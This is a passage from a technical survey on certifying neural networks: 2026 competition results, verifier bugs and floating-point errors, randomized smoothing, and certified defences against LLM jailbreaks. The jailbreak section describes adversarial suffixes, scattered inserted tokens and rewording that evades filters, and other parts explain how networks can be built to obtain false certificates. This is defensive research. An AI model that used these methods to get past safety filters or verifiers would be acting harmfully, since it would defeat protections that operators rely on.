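Our small network shows how this can hurt performance. Dividing its three output weights by 3 lowers the interval bound from 4 to 4/3, so the method that needs the least computation can now prove that f stays below 1.5. But the division also lowers the peak of f from 1 to 1/3. If the task requires a peak of 1, the network now performs it worse.

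Real networks also lose accuracy when they are trained to be certifiable. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 easily exceeds 90% accuracy, while the certified networks in the next table reach about 84% or 85% for a radius of 2/255 and about 57% for 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that careful tuning improves the trade-off at small radii, but that there has been little progress at larger ones since interval-based training began. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. In their own experiments, tuning on separate images always gave worse results, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

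In principle, a network can have tight interval bounds without computing a very different function. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses results showing that such networks exist, but the known construction is likely to produce exponentially large ones.

### What 2,994 timeouts leave open

Ladner and colleagues report an unusually large test of networks made by certified training. They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, the verifier attempted all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties (5%), and those timeouts alone used more than 830 hours of computing.

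The table divides each network's test images into four groups. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy, the certified accuracy (the share proved robust) and the timeouts, and the "refuted" column contains the remaining images. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes, and CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer design with a wider version.

| Images and radius | Network | Misclassified | Correct but refuted | Timed out | Proved robust |
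|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 6.58% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 14.63% | 10.76% | 14.33% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 1.34% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 42.26% | 21.82% | 1.32% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 58.79% | 11.04% | 2.36% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 58.11% | 9.53% | 4.01% | 28.35% |

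The wide network at 2/255 is demonstrably fragile on fewer than 11% of all images, though readers of the usual summary, "85% accurate, 60% certified", may think it is fragile on a quarter of them. Abstention accounts for more than half of the gap between its accuracy and its certified accuracy. At 8/255, more than 90% of the gap is due to real fragility, so a better verifier could recover little of it. One likely reason for the difference is that training for a larger radius pushes a network harder towards weights that are easy to verify.

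Certified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure. This gives a safe lower limit on a single network's robustness, but it can mislead when we compare two. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide network's. The percentages are comparable because the verifier attempted the same 10,000 images for both networks. Adding the timeouts to the proved images gives an upper limit, so the standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so we cannot tell which network is more robust.

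Which network is ahead depends on how many of the undecided images are robust. If the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide one is ahead whenever that share exceeds 74%. The same limits imply that certified recall, which we usually can't measure, is at least 91% for the standard network and at least 81% for the wide one.

The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but the order within each pair would change only if the robust share of undecided images differed greatly between the two networks. If that share is equal, the standard network remains ahead at 8/255 and the wide one on TinyImageNet.

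The 2026 competition provides some indirect evidence about the undecided images. Kaulen selected 60 of these properties for it, ten per network, giving more weight to difficult ones. Eighteen had timed out in the original test. The total time limit averaged six minutes per property. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 33, including 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a short search and then applies linear relaxation, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

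More powerful tools therefore gained proofs but no counterexamples. This suggests that counterexamples tend to turn up early and that most undecided images are robust, which would favour the wide network. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is small and the better tools may also miss counterexamples that a basic search misses. SoundnessBench contains problems deliberately built with counterexamples of this kind.

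More time would settle some cases, but few for the time it takes. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than allow longer time limits.

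### Larger networks and transformers

Verifiers have improved a great deal on small networks. One long-standing benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property. Across the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems and SuperSimple 46%. These rates don't measure how often a verifier would abstain in ordinary use, because several contributors removed easy problems from their benchmarks.

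Most of the networks in the competition have fewer than four million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest, a 2014 image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. Large language models commonly have hundreds of billions. Some of the 18 problems for VGG-16 allow changes to only one pixel, and others allow changes to every pixel.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard tools must fit all the weights and bounding lines onto one processor, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several. Faster software also helps. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a tool, Scepter, whose test networks include a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million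 neurons. But a verifier can compute a bound for a huge network and still prove nothing with it, as the bound of 4 in our example shows. For networks too large for exact methods, the software of Tumlin and colleagues offers a test based on sampling, with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are also difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. The product of two uncertain numbers is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. Transformer verification is still at an early stage. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify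 only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team that contributed them also replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify.

Several groups are now trying to verify language models, often with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes a set of possible values as a centre plus directions in which the values can shift together, so it keeps some of the connections between values that intervals lose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models layer by layer. The results are sound but incomplete. Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose group develops the verifier NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

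*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would keep the same most likely next word when its input shifts slightly. Analysing all 50,257 vocabulary entries exactly would take too much computation, so the method analyses a few leading candidates in detail. Its overall bound relies partly on a safety margin from experiments, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof in the sense of this section.

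For text, it is also unclear what the radius should be, because sentences have no natural unit of change like a pixel's brightness level. The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, and generates variants with the same meaning. A language model turns each variant into a list of numbers, and the benchmark draws a box around the results. The verifier must show that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or paraphrases outside the box.

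## When verifiers were wrong: bugs, rounding and the penalty for a false proof

A verifier's proof can be false even for the inputs it covers. Soundness theorems apply to an algorithm, but the verdict comes from software, which can have bugs. Marabou, which finished third in the 2024 neural network verification competition, used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, for part of its work. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, note that on one set of image transformers Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no violation exists, where they expected counterexamples. The developers of a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, found the fault.

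Pen-and-paper proofs can also contain mistakes. The 2017 proof that verification is NP-complete uses a condition meant to force an input to be close to 0 or 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that every number between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, and give one that works.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually run networks in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of ReLU, defined as x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

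| | x = 15 | x = 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| x + 1, as stored | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, as computed | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The numbers the format can store are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. The second sum therefore rounds up, which makes the result of the division too small. A proof that SoftSign never decreases holds for the mathematical function but not for the program.

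Such small errors matter when an input lies very close to the boundary between two classes. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) credits Jia and Rinard with being the first to exploit this, in 2021. They searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary and found some that complete verifiers had falsely certified as robust. Zombori and colleagues then built networks that a complete verifier certifies as robust even though a hidden trigger changes their answer. Szász and colleagues planted triggers that depend on how the computer runs the network, such as the order in which it adds numbers.

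These attacks targeted complete verifiers, which leave no safety margin. Murray asked whether a more cautious method would leave enough margin to cover rounding errors. A *Lipschitz certifier* computes a limit L on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an image if the top class leads every other by more than L × ε. Tobler and colleagues had already built such a certifier, with a machine-checked proof of its code. It calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

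Murray still found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii of about two millionths or less, too small to matter. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual radii. Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.

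The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray's search found an image within the radius that was classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. It can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. Anyone who supplies a network can therefore obtain false certificates for it, even from a certifier whose code is formally verified.

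### Incorrect results in 2026

The 2026 competition's regular track had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result. The last column gives each tool's penalties as a share of all the verdicts it returned.

| Tool | Solved | Incorrect | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
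| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

The other five tools had no penalties. One of them was Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, which solved 3,108 problems.

The count of incorrect results includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, which are penalised even when the property is false. Agate's total is so high largely because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. On the safeNLP benchmark, where the best tools found 662 violations, Agate received 661 penalties, so it had probably found nearly all of the violations but recorded them incorrectly.

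A false proof makes a certifier unsound, but a bad counterexample doesn't, because it doesn't certify anything as safe. The published penalty totals don't separate the two errors, so we can't tell how many of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties or nnenum's 58 were for false proofs.

### Catching errors when nobody knows the answer

On most benchmarks, a tool loses points for a false proof only if a rival finds a counterexample. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 problems in the image transformer benchmark on which Marabou had failed in 2024. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no other tool proved more than 111. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false.

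Benchmarks with known answers are a stronger check. The 2026 competition used 60 problems from SoundnessBench, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple's basic search found none of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 and proved 14 properties, but received its only penalty on the remaining problem. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the same benchmark.

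The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas into small networks. Its author, Edoardo Manino, knew in advance that 50 of the 100 formulas had a solution, which corresponds to a violating input. Each input x lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a true or false value. The network checks that x is exactly 0 or 1 by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at those two values. A search that stops at 0.999 gets 0.001 instead of zero, so it hasn't found a valid counterexample. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark.

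Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct answers. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values at each stage fall within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds means the verifier has an error, but passing the test doesn't show that the verifier is sound.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival's proof because of it. Ladner and colleagues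 acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so the closest cases can still depend on how it runs the network.

### When a tool should answer

With 10 points for a correct verdict and a penalty of 150 for an incorrect one, a tool that is right with probability p gains, on average,

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points by answering. This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. A valid proof leaves no room for doubt, so p mainly reflects how likely the software is to have a bug that affects the problem.

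The SoundnessBench results show the rule's effect. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 problems, got 59 right and scored 440 points. Vibecheck abstained on seven, got the other 53 right and scored 530. NeuralSAT would have finished third overall instead of fourth if it had answered "unknown" on the 94 problems where it received penalties.

A threshold of 93.75% is still low for verdicts that are called proofs. On safeNLP, nnenum gave 841 correct verdicts and 54 incorrect ones, about one error in every 17 verdicts, and still finished with a positive score. SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs and declares that the property holds if none of those it finds is a violation, without computing sound bounds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs.

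The penalty also has a limit, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. Once a tool's total is negative, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT ended with −3,270 points and Agate with −97,530, and both scored zero.

Someone who relies on certificates can set a stricter threshold than the competition's. If a false clearance does C times as much harm as a correct verdict does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p that the verdict is correct exceeds C/(C + 1). The competition's rule corresponds to C = 15, which gives a threshold of 93.75%. With C = 10,000, the threshold is 99.99%.

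### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers can analyse the code that runs a network, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, 450 known to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe. The programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes per program.

On average, the tools were right on 11% of programs, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. The 3% is the unconditional error, which counts every program, including the inconclusive ones. The conditional error, which counts only the programs that received a verdict, was 22% (225 of 1,018 verdicts). Most of these errors were false alarms. Ten were false verdicts of "safe", all from PeSCo, which declared 34 programs safe in total.

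The tools returned nearly all their wrong verdicts within the first few seconds, while their correct ones were spread more evenly over the 15 minutes, so a very quick verdict deserves extra suspicion. More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, but almost a third came within seconds, often because the tool didn't support a mathematical function in the program.

CBMC, the tool with the most correct verdicts, often treated the result of such a function as an arbitrary number, which seems to have caused many of its false alarms. When the researchers supplied code for the functions, CBMC's errors fell from 121 to 25, but its correct verdicts also fell, from 371 to 354. The same change raised PeSCo's false "safe" verdicts from 10 to 27.

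The researchers also ran old versions of ESBMC, a verifier they help to develop. The 2022 version declared 234 of the 462 unsafe programs safe. The cause was a faulty implementation of k-induction, a standard method for proving that a property holds however long a program runs. Nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench came out in 2023. The 2024 version made no errors, but it gave only 162 correct verdicts, compared with 436 the year before. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts, but also ten new false verdicts of "safe". The 2026 version again made no errors, but its correct verdicts fell to 114.

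### Repairs and their costs

Murray's solution to rounding in the network is to calculate how far it could move the scores and subtract this from the lead. The certifier then requires

lead − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the original image and E₂ limits it on any altered image within the radius. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

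Accounting for rounding lowers coverage. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method both certified and classified correctly. "Measured" is a version of Murray's method that also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to estimate the rounding more tightly. GPUPoly is an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, and its figures are for a somewhat smaller set of changes to each image.

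| Images | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, rounding included | Murray, measured | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

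On four of the five datasets, GPUPoly remains sound by abstaining on almost everything. Murray's method loses little except on CIFAR-10, where the measurements recover more than half of the loss but raise the time per image from about 6 to 14 milliseconds. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method also certifies nothing, which is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16 bits or fewer. Many of these chips add up their 16-bit products in 32 bits, which would reduce the error, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this.

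Formal verification of the certifier protects against bugs in its code. Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses exact fractions, so preparing it for the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours. Murray cut the time to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding error. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, has checked the theory behind the faster method, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that implement it. Murray tested that code against the verified certifier's output.

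A third repair is to check each of the verifier's proofs separately, without verifying the verifier itself. For the small network in the previous section, the verifier would record the split at x = 0 and the inequalities that keep f at or below 1 on each half. A much simpler program could then confirm them in exact fractions, and users would need to trust only that program. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A search that splits the problem into millions of parts produces a very long proof, because the verifier must justify every part, and a long proof takes time to write and check. If time runs out first, the result is another abstention. Proof checking could have exposed Marabou's fault, but it wouldn't have caught the false certificates for Murray's altered networks unless the inequalities also allowed for rounding.

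## Randomized smoothing: a robustness certificate from noisy samples

The verifiers described so far follow the arithmetic inside a network, so they scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and finds the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

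The noise is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The *smoothed classifier* assigns an image the class that the network gives most often to noisy copies of it. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the certifier estimates it:

1. Make a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
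2. Make a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies and count how many the network puts in the guessed class.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of the guessed class. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α.
4. If p is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise, return the class and certify it within the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The second sample has to be fresh because the guessed class may have won the first vote partly by luck. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5 because 93.3% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.5 standard deviations above its centre.

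The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### Why the radius follows

Suppose the network labels 93.3% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". If an attacker alters the photograph slightly, every noisy copy shifts by the same amount, and the network may label some of them differently. The 93.3% is all we know about the network, so we have to assume the worst case, in which the share labelled "cat" falls as fast as possible. Cohen and colleagues show that in this case a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else, and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards it.

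Since 93.3% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.5σ from the centre. If the attacker moves the image a distance d, the share of "cat" votes is at least Φ(1.5 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. This share stays above one half while d is less than 1.5σ. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.75.

No certifier can guarantee a larger radius from p alone, but the smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate shows. For example, if an image is a single number x, a network might output "dog" in a narrow band around zero and "cat" everywhere else. If 49% of the noisy copies fall in the band when x = 0, fewer do at any other x, so the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" everywhere. But at x = 0, p is at most 51%, so the certified radius is at most about 0.025σ. Randomized smoothing is therefore incomplete even with unlimited samples.

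### What more samples buy

With finite samples, even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. The table shows the largest radius the certifier can return for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all in the same class | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many noisy copies multiplies the radius by only about two and a half. When every copy gets the same label, as in these cases, the lower bound is α^(1/n), the zero-failure bound from the first section. Its conditions hold by design because the tester generates the noise.

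More copies also reduce abstention. With 100 copies, the guessed class needs at least 66% of the votes for p to exceed one half, but with 100,000 it needs only about 50.5%.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without random sampling, objects that smoothing can certify inputs that are not robust. It argues that the usual 0.1% limit on such errors is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second point is weaker than it sounds. If the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the certified radius by only about 5%, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Total computation is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts certification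 time by a factor of nearly ten by calculating how noise passes through a simplified, linear version of the network.

### A certificate for the vote, not the network

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies an image and then uses the original network's single answer has no guarantee. The operator has to keep running the vote in everyday use, though 100 copies may be enough when the operator needs only the class and not the radius.

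This everyday version abstains if the two leading classes are too close. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69% and the share of wrong answers from 23% to 30%.

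An attacker can cause abstentions without breaking the certificate by altering an image until the vote is almost evenly split. In the cat example, "cat" keeps its majority up to a distance of 0.75, but near that distance 100 copies would rarely be enough for a verdict. They would almost always be enough if "cat" had more than 80% of the votes, but that share is guaranteed only up to a distance of about 0.33. An operator who cannot tolerate many abstentions should therefore plan for the smaller radius.

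Like a verifier's proof, the certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 75% for every input, which is useless but receives a certificate every time. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. If the attacker's changes were smaller than the certified radius, they did not change the classifier's answer, but the certificate does not measure how large they were.

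### Noise, accuracy and the best results so far

A larger σ makes larger radii possible, but it also hides more of the image. The network then makes more mistakes, and it abstains more often because its votes are more likely to be split. The 2019 results in the table below are dated, but they show this trade-off. The zeros are due to the limit on samples. For instance, with 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, no image can receive a radius of 2.

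Most of the progress since then has come from removing noise from the copies before the network classifies them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) did this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, so an ordinary classifier could do the voting without special training. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea and raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36% to 53%.

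Diffusion models sometimes restore an image wrongly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*) searched for noise that the diffusion model handles especially badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*) chose the noise level σ separately for each image. One smoothed classifier picks σ and certifies that small changes to the image would not alter this choice. A second classifies the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

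The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each method classified correctly and certified at the stated radius. Abstentions count as failures.

| Method | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
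| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 for all images | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 1 for all images | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74 | 61 | 48 | 34 | 17 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, better σ for each radius | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 images, so each could be off by almost ten percentage points. The improvement from 53% to 56% at radius 1.5 since 2023 may therefore be due to chance. Choosing σ for each image beat an earlier method of the same type at radii up to 1.5, but using σ = 0.5 for every image did slightly better at those radii. However, choosing σ for each image lets the same system also certify some images at radius 2.

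Smoothing still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Sun and colleagues' classifier, a large model called BEiT, scores 88.6% without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Its accuracy falls to 74% with σ = 0.5 and 56% with σ = 1.

### Certificates for prompts

Some defences for language models apply the same idea to text. They protect against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. One common type adds a string of apparent gibberish to the request. Since text has no natural equivalent of Gaussian noise, the defences delete, mask or alter parts of the prompt.

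The clearest guarantee comes from erase-and-check, a method without randomness introduced by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends 15 tokens to hide it. With a limit of 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method is certain to reject the prompt. The share of harmful prompts with a certificate is therefore the share that the filter flags before any attack.

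The same argument works for a block of tokens inserted anywhere, or for tokens scattered through the prompt, if the method tries every possible deletion. The table shows the results for two filters, the language model Llama 2 and the much smaller classifier DistilBERT.

| Added tokens | Filter | Limit | Harmful prompts certified | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Llama 2 | 20 | 92% | 3% |
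| At the end | DistilBERT | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| One block anywhere | DistilBERT | 30 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Scattered | DistilBERT | 6 | 100% | 0.8% |

Without erase-and-check, an attack with just 12 added tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero.

Rejections take the place of abstentions here, since a rejected prompt may be harmful or may only look harmful once shortened. For example, "How can I kill my neighbour's weeds?" is harmless but looks harmful if the end is deleted. The low rejection rates may rise in real use, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts and real users' prompts are more varied. The DistilBERT figure of 100% comes from only 120 harmful prompts, taken from the same collection as its training examples.

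Scattered tokens require the most checks. For a prompt of 40 tokens and a limit of 20 added tokens, the method needs 21 checks if the additions are at the end and about 600 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered, it needs more than 600 billion. Even with a limit of six scattered tokens, the method took 28 seconds per prompt.

Another group of defences relies on voting, as smoothing does for images. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the prompt, except for a fixed section that the attacker is assumed unable to change. The certificate covers a limited number of altered tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each vote uses a random 10. If an attacker alters 5 tokens, 58% of the shortened copies contain none of them. At most 42% of the votes can change,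 so a verdict that had more than 92% of the votes before the attack cannot be overturned. To tolerate 20 altered tokens, each copy could keep no more than 3 of the 100, which is seldom enough for a model to judge a request.

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 to cope better with missing text. Their method cut the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter individual characters. These figures measure performance on known attacks and ordinary requests, not the share of prompts certified or of harmless prompts refused.

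SmoothLLM, which changes random characters and combines the model's replies, has a weaker guarantee. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimates ε from two known attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but its bound on the chance of stopping an attack applies only to attacks that behave like those two, and a new attack may behave differently. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also offers a guarantee, and its method works with closed models because it doesn't need access to their internals.

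### Are the certified changes too small to matter?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Certified regions are often so small that an attacker can move an input outside them with changes nobody would notice. They can also have the wrong shape, since a slight rotation of an image alters many pixel values at once.

The numbers for ImageNet support this. A photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so a radius of 1, spread evenly, allows each value to change by only two-thirds of a brightness level. Changing every value by two levels is still invisible but requires a radius of just over 3. The best method in the table certified 29% of images at radius 3. Cohen and colleagues point out that doubling an image's resolution in each direction doubles the achievable radius. It also quadruples the number of pixels, so the change allowed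 to each stays the same.

Certificates can also understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that detect network intrusions and found that the share of inputs that withstood an attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy. But the comparison makes the classifiers look more robust than they are, because it excluded inputs they had misclassified before the attack and the attack was designed against a different model.

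For text, whether the objection holds depends on the attack. Kumar and colleagues note that one automated attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 with only 20 added tokens, which is within their certified limit. Raising the limit for tokens added at the end takes only one more check per token. But an attacker can rewrite the request instead. No limit on added tokens covers that, and the certificate doesn't apply if the filter doesn't recognise the new wording.

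Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They think the only reliable information certifiers currently give users is that an input has no certificate. An operator can act on this by sending uncertified inputs to a fallback, as long as the fallback can handle an attacker who deliberately causes abstentions.

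## Selective classification: clearing the easy cases and leaving the rest to people

*Selective classification* aims for correct answers, whereas robustness certificates cover only an answer's stability. The classifier answers when its confidence is high and leaves the other cases to a person. The guarantee comes from counting mistakes on cases with known answers, because no calculation on the pixels can prove that a photograph shows a cat.

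### Chow's rule

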